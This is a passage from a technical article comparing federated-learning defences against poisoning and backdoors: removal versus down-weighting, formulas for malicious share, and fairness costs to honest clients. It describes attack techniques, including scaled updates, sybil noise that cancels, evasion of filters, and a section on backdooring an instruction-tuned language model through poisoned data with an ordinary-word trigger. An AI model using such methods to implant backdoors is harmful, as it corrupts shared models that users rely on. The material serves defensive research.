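| Client | Summed updates | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Rescaled value r | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (honest) | (5, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Q (honest) | (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| R (honest) | (3, 0, 4) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
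| Y (sybil) | (0, 3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Z (sybil) | (0, 4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0 |

Both sybils have a weight of zero. But P and Q, whose data presumably overlap, also have weights near zero, so the model now learns almost entirely from R. Pardoning made this worse. It raised the weight of R, which resembled the sybil Y, and the server then rescaled the other clients' weights relative to R's. Without pardoning, P and Q would each have ended with a weight of 0.72.

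FoolsGold may therefore wrongly reduce the weight of honest clients whose updates are similar. Fung and colleagues report one such error on network-traffic data, where the server mistook an honest client for an accomplice of the attacker. In most of their tests, each class of data belonged to a single client, which keeps honest updates far apart, but they also found that FoolsGold worked when clients' data overlapped. Abacha and colleagues, however, say that it performs poorly on non-IID data because honest updates may align there too.

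FoolsGold did worst against an attacker with a single client, whose updates have no sybil's updates to resemble. It also doesn't limit the length of updates, so an attacker can make up for a low weight by sending a longer one. Fung and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences and suggest running FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum. Attackers can also add opposite noise to two sybils' updates, so that the updates look different but the noise cancels in the sum. FoolsGold still became a standard defence for testing new attacks. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) counts it in six of the attack papers it surveys, second only to Krum, with eight.

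### Agreement with everyone else

He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SPMC*, a defence presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compare each client with all the others taken together. They call the model built from everyone except client i its marginal coalition. With equal weights, and wⱼ for the model that client j returns, it is

M₋ᵢ = (sum of wⱼ over all clients j other than i) / (n − 1)

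The server uses cosine similarity to measure how well a client's model agrees with the collective one, then converts the result into a "marginal contribution" score. Clients with high scores get more weight, and He and colleagues write that the weight of those that deviate is "reduced or eliminated". The server needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers.

Comparing each client with the average of the others stops it from influencing the average it is judged against. In the Krum example, the average of all five updates is (−0.2, −0.2), which points the same way as X. Without X, the average is (4.75, 4.75), which points exactly opposite to X. But X still affects the averages used to judge the honest clients. Without A, the average is (−1.25, −1.25), which points exactly opposite to A, so A looks just as hostile as X did. SPMC compares whole models rather than updates,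 so its numbers would differ, but one very long update can distort any average.

The penalty falls on honest clients whose data differ from most other clients' data. Abacha and colleagues add that when honest clients are diverse, a careful attacker can raise its own weight by agreeing with any sufficiently large group of them. They also object that SPMC applies one weight to the whole update, although backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers of the network, so a low weight discards useful learning along with the backdoor.

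The second part of SPMC runs on the clients. During local training, each client checks whether its gradient (the direction in which its data push the model) departs strongly from the direction of the marginal model. If it does, the client projects the gradient, replacing it with the nearest one in an acceptable direction. He and colleagues call this self-purification. It could protect an honest client that has unknowingly collected poisoned data, but an attacker who controls a client's training procedure can skip the step.

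### Where down-weighting becomes removal

FLTrust down-weights client updates that are at less than a right angle to the server's update and removes the rest. Cao and colleagues exclude updates with a negative cosine because a negative weight would reverse the update before adding it to the model.

FoolsGold is even closer to a filter. With κ at 1, its logit function gives a weight of zero to any client whose rescaled value is below 0.378, a weight of one to any client above 0.622, and a partial weight to those in between. The cut-off of 0.5 that Abacha and colleagues used to count FoolsGold's detections therefore matters only for clients with partial weights.

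RFA and clipping never reduce an update's weight to zero, but they can make it tiny. In the RFA example, X ended with 0.4% of the weight. Dropping X from the last repetition would move the result only from (4.23, 4.13) to (4.33, 4.24).

The rules are therefore better described by how quickly the weight falls as an update looks more suspicious. A filter cuts the weight from one to zero at a single point. In FoolsGold the weight falls steeply but not instantly, in FLTrust it falls in proportion to the drop in cosine similarity, and in RFA it falls more and more slowly as distance grows.

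### The case for down-weighting

A gradual rule gives similar clients similar weights. FLTrust, for example, gives clients with cosines of 0.60 and 0.58 weights of 0.60 and 0.58. AlignIns instead removes a client that lies slightly more than one standard deviation from the median and keeps one that lies slightly less, though the difference between them may be only noise. Gradual weighting matters most when honest and malicious scores overlap, because any cut-off will then misclassify some clients, and a filter either removes an honest client entirely or keeps a malicious one at full weight. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking the Illusion* that defences usually expect honest clients to sit close together and malicious ones to be outliers, and that this holds only for IID data.

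Down-weighting also keeps suspicious clients in the round. In Fung and colleagues' handwriting test, each of the ten honest clients held a different digit, so a server that removes the client with the 1s gets no honest updates trained on 1s. In the twenty-client round, with λ = 0.3, each of the five honest clients flagged by mistake supplies 2.2% of the average, compared with 5% under FedAvg and nothing under removal. If one of them is the only source of some digit, the model will keep getting that digit wrong and the client will keep sending strong corrections, so even a small weight may be enough for the model to learn the digit over many rounds. But the same reasoning applies to a backdoor, because triggered examples are also rare, the model doesn't give them the attacker's label at first, and the malicious clients keep sending updates to change that.

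Mistakes are also easier to undo when the server keeps a memory of each client. Abacha and colleagues average a client's scores over all the rounds in which the server has scored it. After m rounds,

score = ((m − 1) / m) × previous score + (1 / m) × this round's score

One unusual round out of ten therefore counts for only a tenth, and an honest client that the clustering misplaced can recover after more normal rounds.

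This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a server still receives updates from clients it has removed and can keep scoring them. Down-weighting reduces how much influence an honest client loses while it waits to be cleared, but it is clearly better only when the alternative is a permanent ban. Keeping past scores can also help an attacker. Under the averaging formula, if a client behaves honestly for fifty rounds and then attacks, honest rounds still make up 98% of its score in the first round of the attack.

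## How much of a backdoor gets through under each choice?

A backdoor enters the shared model through the malicious clients' share of the weighted average. Under FedAvg, that share is 20% when four of twenty clients are attackers. Removing or down-weighting suspicious updates usually reduces it, and a short formula gives the reduction from the weight λ and the detector's two rates.

### The malicious share

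Suppose a round has m malicious and b honest clients. The detector flags a fraction D of the malicious ones (its true-positive rate) and a fraction F of the honest ones (its false-positive rate), and every flagged update gets weight λ.

The detector misses m(1 − D) malicious clients, which keep a weight of 1, and the other mD have a weight of λ. The sum gives the total malicious weight, and the honest weight follows in the same way:

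malicious weight = m(1 − D) + λmD = m(1 − D(1 − λ))

honest weight = b(1 − F(1 − λ))

malicious share = malicious weight / (malicious weight + honest weight)

With λ = 1, D and F do not affect the share, which is m / (m + b), as under FedAvg. With λ = 0, only the clients the detector did not flag remain.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) uses this weighting unchanged. Every flagged client gets the same low weight, every other client gets 1, and the server divides by the sum of the weights. The detector flags a client when its reported training loss (a measure of its model's error) jumps or stalls. On handwritten digits, with one malicious client among five, the final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for FedAvg. The attack planted no backdoor, so the result does not directly show how the weighting affects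 the attack success rate (ASR). The attack consisted of false loss reports, which FedAvg does not use, so something else in the malicious client's behaviour must have lowered the undefended model's accuracy. An attacker who reported a smooth loss would keep its full weight.

### Why the detector decides between removal and FedAvg

Dividing the malicious weight by the honest weight gives a ratio that rises and falls with the malicious share:

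malicious weight / honest weight = (m / b) × (1 − D(1 − λ)) / (1 − F(1 − λ))

As the server lowers λ, the top of the last fraction shrinks in proportion to D and the bottom in proportion to F. The slope of the ratio with respect to 1 − λ is

(m / b) × (F − D) / (1 − F(1 − λ))²

Lowering the weight λ on flagged updates reduces the malicious share of the total weight only if the detector flags malicious clients at a higher rate (D) than honest ones (F). In that case the share keeps falling until λ = 0, so removal gives the smallest malicious share. If D is less than F, the share rises as λ falls, and removal is the worst choice. If the two rates are equal, the share is the same as under FedAvg whatever the weight.

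The table applies the formula to the twenty-client round. In every row the detector wrongly flags five of the sixteen honest clients, so F is 31%.

| Malicious clients flagged | D | Share under FedAvg | Share under removal | Share with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 20% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 20% | 15.4% | 17.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 20% | 21.4% | 20.9% |
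| 0 of 4 | 0% | 20% | 26.7% | 24.2% |

Down-weighting to 0.3 with perfect detection lets through 8.8%, about as much as removal with a detector that misses one attacker in four. When both use the same detector, removal lets less through in the first three rows. In the last two, D is below 31%, and ignoring the flags would have worked better than either choice. Down-weighting does less damage there because it stays closer to FedAvg.

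The earlier Multi-Krum example is a case of D = 0. The filter removed a quarter of the honest clients and no attackers, so the attacker's share of the average rose from a fifth to a quarter.

A server can't measure D or F in a real deployment because it doesn't know which clients are malicious. Researchers can, and they can also tell whether D exceeds F from precision, the fraction of flagged clients that are malicious. D exceeds F exactly when precision is higher than the fraction of malicious clients in the whole round. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, FLAME's precision against a fixed trigger was 4.1%, counting only rounds that contained an attacker. Each of those rounds had ten clients, so at least 10% were malicious, and FLAME's filter did worse than picking clients at random. The ASR was 84.2%, compared with 58.2% under FedAvg. The formula predicts an increase, but FLAME also clips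 updates and adds noise, so the filter may not be responsible for the whole difference.

With a good detector, down-weighting suspicious updates can let through much more malicious influence than removing them. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) reports a filter that accepted 4.18% of malicious and 90.30% of honest updates when clients' data differed moderately. The attackers trained on deliberately wrong labels and planted no backdoor. In the twenty-client round, those rates would leave a malicious share of 1.1% if rejected updates were removed and 8.1% if they kept a weight of 0.3. When clients' data differed more, the filter accepted 11.45% of malicious and 76.90% of honest updates, which would give shares of 3.6% and 10.2%. In both cases, most of the malicious share under down-weighting comes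 from attackers that the detector has already found.

### Longer updates

The formula treats all updates as equally long although, as the case for removal showed, an attacker can make up for a small weight by sending a longer update. Let β be the length of the malicious updates relative to the honest ones. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* models a round in this way, with one honest and one malicious group. If the two groups push in opposite directions, the model moves the attackers' way once

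β × malicious share > honest share

The attackers' scaling factor β has to exceed 4 when the malicious share is 20%, and 10.4 when it is 8.8%. Down-weighting therefore forces the attackers to use a larger β, but multiplying by 10.4 is no harder than multiplying by 4.

Removal stops an attacker from gaining influence with a longer update only if the filter catches that update. If the filter misses one of four attackers, that attacker alone can restore the ratio of malicious to honest influence under FedAvg by sending an update 2.75 times as long. The server therefore needs to limit update length whether it removes suspicious updates or down-weights them.

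Dao and colleagues tested an attack in which malicious clients take part in a single round and rely on scaling up their updates. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 99.4% under FedAvg, 100% under FoolsGold, which reduces weights but doesn't limit the length of updates, and 0% under norm clipping.

### Many small pushes

Clipping did far worse when Dao and colleagues spread the attack over 300 rounds, with malicious clients taking part whenever the server happened to pick them. For the fixed trigger, norm clipping left an attack success rate (ASR) of 48.9%, not far below the 58.2% under FedAvg. No single update needed a large norm, because each could build on the earlier ones.

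Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, had already found that an attacker can gradually insert a backdoor despite clipping or RFA, the geometric-median rule. They used "edge-case" backdoors, whose triggers are natural inputs that rarely occur in the training data. For CIFAR-10, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". The attacker joined one round in ten, alongside nine honest clients, so it contributed roughly a tenth of the average in those rounds and 1% over the whole attack. It only had to poison its training data and could otherwise follow the normal procedure.

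Removal did better against this simple attacker. Training on the poisoned photographs made the attacker's update large, so Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected it in the image task. But when the attacker also kept its update close to the current model, the backdoor got past all the defences in the comparison. Krum could even strengthen the backdoor, because it applies a single update per round and the malicious share is 100% when that update is the attacker's.

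A simple model of repeated rounds shows when a smaller share limits a backdoor and when it only delays it. Let x stand for how strongly the model has learned the backdoor. Suppose malicious clients acting alone would add g to it in each round, and honest clients acting alone would undo a fraction h of it. With malicious share s,

new x = x + s × g − (1 − s) × h × x

The growth stops when the last two terms cancel, which happens at

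x = (s / (1 − s)) × (g / h)

In the twenty-client round, s / (1 − s) is 0.25 under FedAvg and 0.096 under down-weighting with perfect detection and a weight of 0.3. Down-weighting therefore keeps the backdoor at 38% of its undefended level for as long as the attack lasts, while perfect removal keeps it at zero.

If h is zero, there is no such ceiling. The attackers then need 228 rounds to add what they would have added in 100 rounds without a defence, and they have enough time to do this if the system trains for years.

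Rare triggers bring h close to zero, because honest clients have no examples that would correct the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the edge-case examples, correctly labelled. The attack weakened in all five tasks, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples. They also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in a hundred. Less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded with enough training.

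For more ordinary triggers, honest training slowly undoes the backdoor. After Dao and colleagues stopped their fixed-trigger attack, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under FedAvg and 127 under norm clipping.

The model leaves out changes that happen during training. In practice, g shrinks as the network learns the backdoor, because triggered examples produce little further change once the network gives the output the attacker wants. A detector's rates also vary from round to round. If a filter repeatedly catches every attacker for nine rounds and none in the tenth, honest training has nine rounds to undo each attack that gets through.

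### From share to attack success

Knowing the correct malicious share isn't enough to predict the attack success rate (ASR). A classifier picks the answer with the highest score. A backdoor raises the score of the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, and the attack succeeds on an input only when that score exceeds the right answer's score. A weak backdoor succeeds on almost no inputs. As the backdoor gets stronger, it starts to succeed on many inputs at about the same point, and once the ASR is near 100%, few inputs remain. Halving the malicious share might therefore cut the ASR from 60% to almost nothing, or from 100% to 99%.

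The share of malicious clients at which the attack success rate (ASR) starts to climb differs greatly between systems. In *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single attacker among twenty clients (5%) reached an ASR of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 when the server had no defence. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), attacks on a model trained to recognise ten kinds of simple drawing reached only 21.9% with 30% of clients malicious, 31.3% with half, and 54.7% with all of them. The clients updated only the last layer of an already accurate network, about 1.3% of its parameters, and the attackers did not scale their updates. Both facts probably made the trigger harder to learn.

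Honest clients' training settings also affect how much of a backdoor gets through. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* reports experiments that raised the honest clients' learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.05 to 0.5, with 10% of clients malicious and the aggregation rule unchanged. The highest ASR the attackers could reach fell by 51.79 percentage points for the Chameleon attack and by 4.32 points for A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger during training. A higher learning rate makes honest updates longer, which helps the defender through β in the previous formula. It may also help the model learn general patterns instead of memorising a trigger.

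Down-weighting can be enough when the backdoor is weak to begin with. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran the same attack against FLTrust, whose server held 1,000 clean drawings. The attack success rate fell from 21.9% to 1.8% with 30% of clients malicious, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with half malicious. They found no measurable loss of accuracy. Some of the effect may have come from removal, because FLTrust gives zero weight to any update that points away from the server's own. It also rescales every update to the length of the server's. The conditions were favourable, since the clean drawings came from the data on which the model was first trained. When all the clients were malicious, FLTrust gave no protection, because a weighted average of backdoored updates is still backdoored.

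### Attackers who know the rule

An adaptive attacker can influence D. If the server removes updates that fail a threshold, the attacker does best to look ordinary, because an update that just passes gets a weight of 1. However, an update that stays close to the honest ones usually carries less of the backdoor. If the server reduces the weight of suspicious updates instead, the attacker may do better to accept the penalty and keep taking part.

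Let q be the fraction of an update's effect that survives when the attacker hides it well enough to escape the detector. In the twenty-client round, the detector still wrongly flags five honest clients. Under removal, the four attackers have no reason to send updates that the server will discard, so they hide, and the ratio of malicious to honest influence is 4q / 11. With a weight of 0.3, the honest weight is 12.5, and the attackers can choose between two ratios:

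hide: 4q / 12.5

accept the weight: 1.2 / 12.5 = 0.096

Down-weighting lets less of the backdoor through than removal if q is above 0.264, meaning that hiding reduces the attackers' effect by less than about three quarters. This advantage comes from keeping the five honest clients in the average and is never more than 12%. If hiding reduces the attackers' effect by more than about three quarters, removal lets less through, and the difference can be much larger. At q = 0.1, the ratio is 0.036 under removal and 0.096 with a weight of 0.3, more than two and a half times as much. Judged only by what gets through, removal is the safer choice against an attacker of unknown skill, provided that the detector catches those who don't hide.

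Some attackers can evade a filter without weakening their backdoor much. In the 200-client test of FLAME described earlier, filtering raised the malicious share of updates from 40% to about two thirds, and the malicious ones that got through carried enough of the backdoor for the attack to succeed every time when the filter was the only defense.

Fenaux and colleagues looked for the limit of what such an attacker can do by assuming one that knows the server's rule and all its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. Few real attackers could know that much. They adapted an attack to each of several defences and recorded the smallest number of malicious clients, out of twenty, needed to break it. They count a backdoor as defeated when its attack success rate (ASR) is below 50%.

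| Defence | What the server does | Attackers needed | ASR with that number | ASR with eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all updates | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Krum | Applies one update | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Norm bounding | Shrinks long updates | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | Filters, clips and adds noise | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | Keeps the 30% of updates with the best scores | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

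The norm bounding row is the most relevant to the malicious share. One malicious client in twenty still reached an ASR of 90.5% when the length of its update was limited. In the worked example, a weight of 0.3 with perfect detection leaves a malicious share of 8.8%, and a filter that misses one attacker leaves 8.3%. Both are above the 5% of clients that was enough for this attack, so neither would be reassuring against it. Fenaux and colleagues add that a bound tight enough to stop the attack would greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

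They also give a general reason to expect filters to fail. A filter that lets the model learn anything has to accept at least one update, so an update that differs little enough from the accepted ones will pass. Whether that update can carry a working backdoor depends on q. Their experiments suggest that it often can, though Multi-Metrics, which removes most of the updates in every round, resisted the attack until a fifth of the clients were malicious. Of the defences in the table, Krum and Multi-Metrics remove updates, one reduces their influence, and FLAME does both. The number of attackers each defence withstood shows no clear pattern by approach.

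### Poisoned data without malicious clients

The share formula assumes that some clients are malicious and the rest are honest. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* studies a case from February 2026 in which all the clients follow the rules, but some of their training examples come from public or crowd-sourced collections that an attacker has contaminated. Ten clients together fine-tune a language model of about seven billion parameters to answer questions. One trigger is the ordinary word "Firstly".

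When a tenth of the training data was poisoned and the poisoned data was spread across all the clients, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%, depending on the model, the question set and the trigger. It was above 70% with 2% of the data poisoned and levelled off near 95% from 6% upwards. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

The paper explains this by treating the backdoor as a signal. Each affected client's update is mostly ordinary learning with a small backdoor component. These components point in nearly the same direction, so they add up when the server averages the updates.

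Every client is then partly malicious, so b in the share formula is zero and the malicious share is 100% at any λ. Removing a client or lowering its weight reduces its useful learning and its part of the backdoor in the same proportion, and the remaining clients carry the same mixture.

Filtering works better when the poisoned data reach only some of the clients. In a test with the poisoning rate fixed at 10%, the ASR without a defence was below 1% when a tenth of the clients were affected and above 60% when four tenths were. In that range, a filter still has a clean majority to compare updates with. Krum and FreqFed (which looks for poisoned updates in the frequency patterns of their parameters) are the two filters mentioned earlier that held up only while that majority lasted. A third defence, FoundationFL, removes no clients. It adds synthetic updates and then combines everything with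 a robust rule such as the median. Under FoundationFL, the ASR climbed gradually even while clean clients were in the majority.

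## What does it cost to turn away honest clients?

If the detector is good enough, removing flagged clients blocks more of a backdoor than reducing their weight does. But removal also discards the honest clients that the detector flags by mistake, which in the twenty-client round were five of the sixteen honest clients. The server then averages fewer updates, so the result is noisier. If those five clients hold data that the other eleven lack, the model also learns less about that data, and this happens again whenever the detector makes the same mistake.

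### Less averaging

Every honest update carries some random error, because a client trains on a limited set of examples in small random batches. Averaging cancels much of it. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ² (a measure of spread), the weighted average of the honest updates has variance

σ² × Σ aᵢ² / (Σ aᵢ)²

For b clients with equal weights, this is σ² / b. With unequal weights, the average is as noisy as a plain average over a smaller number of clients, the effective number of honest clients:

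effective number = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

FedAvg averages all sixteen honest clients, while removing the five flagged ones leaves eleven. If those five each get a weight of 0.3 instead, the effective number of honest clients is (11 + 1.5)² / (11 + 0.45), or 13.6. This recovers a little over half of the loss from removal.

Compared with FedAvg, the variance is 45% higher under removal and 17% higher with a weight of 0.3. Neither increase is serious if training is long, because random errors differ from round to round and mostly cancel. A server with plenty of clients can also offset removal by inviting 45% more of them to each round, which restores the effective number of clients to sixteen.

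### Bias against unusual data

Suppose the five flagged clients share a trait, such as a dialect, and their average update differs from that of the other eleven. Under FedAvg the five supply 31% of the honest clients' total weight, so they move the honest average 31% of the way across the gap from the eleven's average to their own. The table compares the treatments, counting honest clients only.

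| | FedAvg | Removal | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of honest clients | 16 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Flagged clients' share of the honest weight | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| Distance from the average of all sixteen, as a share of the gap | 0% | 31% | 19% |

The reduced weight recovers 53% of the lost averaging but removes only 38% of the bias. The bias also points the same way in every round for as long as the detector flags the same clients, so it doesn't cancel over time.

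The false-positive rate does not distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. If a detector flags five of 16 honest clients in each round, its rate is 31% whether it picks them at random or always flags the same five. Random picks make each honest client miss about a third of its rounds, while always flagging the same five keeps those clients out of training entirely.

A detector that looks for outliers is likely to make systematic mistakes. *Coward* (2025), which describes a backdoor detector, gives an example with one malicious client among honest ones whose data varied widely. The malicious updates were slightly shorter than most honest updates and did not stand out, while some honest clients had a lot of data and a very lopsided mix of classes.

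The filters' rules can also disadvantage a minority of honest clients. With twenty clients and four expected attackers, Krum scores each update against its 14 nearest neighbours, so any group of fewer than fifteen similar clients is scored partly against outsiders. FLAME keeps only a cluster of at least eleven, so six honest clients who speak the same dialect can't form an acceptable cluster by themselves, however similar their updates are.

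### The airline experiment

Wang and colleagues used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as a backdoor, and also tested whether the defences that stop it reject honest clients who have the same kind of photograph. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, ten in each round, and an attacker who joined at a fixed frequency. They divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted how often the server accepted each client's updates. CIFAR-10 has no Southwest planes, so the honest clients' photographs were useful training data.

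Krum never selected an update from any of these clients, honest or malicious. It applies one update per round, so an average client among 200 would be selected only about once in 200 rounds, and a single client never being selected would mean little. But the ten honest holders together should have been selected about once in 20 rounds.

Multi-Krum occasionally accepted honest holders' updates, but only when several holders appeared in the same round. Krum's scoring explains this, because the holders' updates were probably close to one another and far from the rest. With ten holders among 200 clients and ten places per round, two or more holders would appear together in about one round in twelve.

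In another test, Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client, Client 0, also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. The attacker tried to plant the Southwest backdoor for 50 rounds in a row. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data by its highest. The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate on every client's data and 0 if it gets all of one client's examples wrong.

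Krum rejected the attacker's updates, but it also rejected Client 0's, so the model did poorly on WOW planes and the ratio was low. Without a defence, Client 0's updates were included and the ratio was higher, but the attacker planted the backdoor. Krum also discarded nearly all the other clients' updates. This did them little harm because their data were random samples of the same collection, whereas only Client 0 had WOW planes.

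A server that keeps most updates should do less damage than Krum, which is an extreme filter. Adding noise, as FLAME does after filtering, can hurt the same clients. Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to the averaged model weakened the backdoor, but larger amounts reduced accuracy more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary test images.

### Evidence since 2020

Later work finds the same problem when clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of using a central server. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) compared six robust methods with weighted averaging in this setting, on three image datasets. Even without an attack, all six made the model less fair to groups within the data, some more than others. The paper attributes this to the methods treating statistical deviation as a sign of malice.

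In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which honest clients a filter rejects. They studied a form of federated learning meant to help the clients whom the model serves worst. Each client multiplies its update by its training loss, so clients with a high loss have more influence. These clients also send larger updates, which a filter may mistake for attacks.

Each round had ten honest clients and, during attacks, four malicious ones. The experiments covered seven attacks meant to degrade the model's overall performance, none of them backdoors. The table gives the range of results across four datasets. The middle column covers only the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

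| Filter | High-loss honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, which filters by length | 22.2% to 35.7% | 61.1% to 68.6% |
| BOBA, which checks whether an update looks like an ordinary mixture of classes | 0.0% to 5.6% | 14.3% to 36.8% |
| FUSE, which allows for updates that the loss has lengthened | 0.0% to 9.7% | 85.7% to 99.8% |

H-nobs rejected up to 91.7% of the high-loss honest updates under its worst attack. BOBA rejected few of them, mainly because it rejected few updates of any kind. Of the three, only FUSE rejected most malicious updates while accepting most high-loss honest ones, but its server needs 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class.

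FUSE also failed badly in one case on AGNews, a collection of news articles. It missed every malicious update from ALIE, an attack that hides within the normal spread of honest updates. Its server always rejects four updates per round, so it must have rejected updates from four of the ten honest clients instead. This attack almost certainly explains FUSE's worst result on AGNews for high-loss honest updates, 68% of which it rejected.

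Evidence from network security is weaker. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that their model missed many rare attacks when the server took the median of each parameter and the clients added strong privacy noise. With the strongest noise, the model detected 52.5% of shellcode attacks and 20% of worms. The test data contained only five worms, and most of the loss came from the noise, so the study provides little evidence of how much robust aggregation alone reduces detection.

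An honest client whose updates are rejected can also lose rewards, as well as influence on the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that schemes for rewarding useful clients may punish "honest but nonconforming clients". A hospital with unusual patients might earn less credit than it should and decide to leave. The server would then lose the benefit of that hospital's data, even if it later corrected the detector.

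### The cost when nobody attacks

A defence can reject honest updates in any round, including those without an attacker, and this can lower the model's accuracy. Dao and colleagues measured both effects on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. Each client holds one writer's characters, so the clients' data differ naturally. Thirty of the 3,550 clients took part in each round. The researchers trained a model from scratch under each defence with no attack and averaged its accuracy over the last 30 rounds. For the detectors, they also measured the share of honest updates flagged in rounds without a malicious client.

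| Defence | Treatment | Honest updates flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | – | 74.8% |
| FLDetector | Removes | 5% | 74.1% |
| DeepSight | Removes | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks long updates | – | 73.3% |
| FLAME | Removes, clips and adds noise | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Removes | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| RFLBAT | Removes | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| RFA | Reduces weights | – | 68.9% |
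| Krum | Keeps one update | – | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | Removes | 99.1% | 61.3% |
| FoolsGold | Reduces weights | – | 10.2% |

Multi-Krum turned away no honest updates because its setting again matched the true number of attackers, which was zero in these rounds, so this result doesn't show that it is a good detector. Since it kept every update, its model should have matched FedAvg's, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Gaps of about that size may therefore come from chance or small differences in set-up. By this standard, FLAME turned away about two in five honest updates with no visible loss of accuracy.

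Even Krum, which used one update out of thirty, lost only 6.6 points. On this dataset, one writer's update seems to be a fair substitute for another's. But the figures are averages over all test images, so the loss could be large for writers with unusual handwriting.

Krum lowers performance more on some tasks than on others. In Sun and colleagues' tests without attacks, it scored 94.0% on handwritten digits, compared with 94.9% for their undefended method, and 72.7% on news articles, compared with 81.5%.

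BackdoorIndicator had a false-positive rate of 99.1%, which would let through only about one honest update every four rounds. It plants a test task in the shared model, using data unlike the clients' own, and then checks how each returned model performs on it. *Coward* reports that honest clients can do well on this kind of check even when the server has planted nothing, which makes them look malicious.

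FoolsGold, a defence that reduces weights, had the worst result. It treats similar updates as suspicious, and people writing the same letters and digits probably send similar updates, so honest clients may have looked like sybils.

*OmniMed-FL* (2026), on clinical diagnosis, found that F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, varied by 0.159 across repeated runs of plain FedAvg with an alpha of 0.1. Variation that large could easily hide a small loss of accuracy caused by a defence. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) finds, in a theoretical analysis, a trade-off between protection against attackers and accuracy when there are none.

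Overestimating the number of attackers also makes the server reject honest clients, even when there are no attackers. In one run on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept the number of rejections at four while reducing the actual number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy held steady, but the share of the honest clients' loss-weighted influence that the server kept fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. That is about what the server would keep if it rejected any four of the ten honest clients.

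### Does a reduced weight solve the problem?

A server can avoid excluding any client by reducing the weights of suspicious updates instead. This helps when a client is suspected only occasionally, but much less when its weight is low in every round.

The model of repeated rounds used earlier for backdoors also applies to a rare class. Suppose only the five flagged honest clients have examples of some letter, and training on the other eleven honest clients' data slowly erodes what the global model has learned about it. Ignoring the attackers, the ratio of the five clients' weight to the others' is 5/11 under FedAvg and 1.5/11 when each of the five gets a weight of 0.3. The global model's learning of the letter then levels off at 30% of the FedAvg level, which may or may not be enough to tell the letter from similar ones. If nothing erodes the learning, the global model still learns the letter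 but needs 2.6 times as many rounds.

So λ holds back a rare honest class much as it holds back a backdoor, and only a better detector can tell them apart.

Rules that set weights without flagging anyone can also shut out honest clients. In the earlier examples, FLTrust gave a weight of zero to an honest client whose kind of data was missing from the server's clean set, and FoolsGold cut the weights of two honest clients to 0.03 because their updates resembled each other. None of these clients would be much better off than if a filter had removed them.

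Reducing the detector's false positives can help more than down-weighting flagged clients instead of removing them. Abacha and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for their own defence, compared with 31% to 32% for the closest competitor. If the detector wrongly flagged a tenth of the sixteen honest clients, removing them would leave an effective number of about 14.4. Giving flagged clients a weight of 0.3 leaves 13.6 when the detector wrongly flags five.

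Better detection requires a way to tell unusual data from bad data. *FedPCA* (2025) combines two signals, training loss and a dispersion score. A high loss may mean either that a client has rare examples or that its labels are wrong. The dispersion score is low for clients with rare data and high for those with common or mislabelled data. The method was designed for honest clients with labelling errors, and an attacker could report false values.

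*Fairis* (2026) bases each client's weight on a fairness score, because some attackers try to make the model unfair while keeping its accuracy normal. Their updates are not unusually far from the others, so a distance-based filter could keep them and remove an honest client with rare data.

### When mistakes matter

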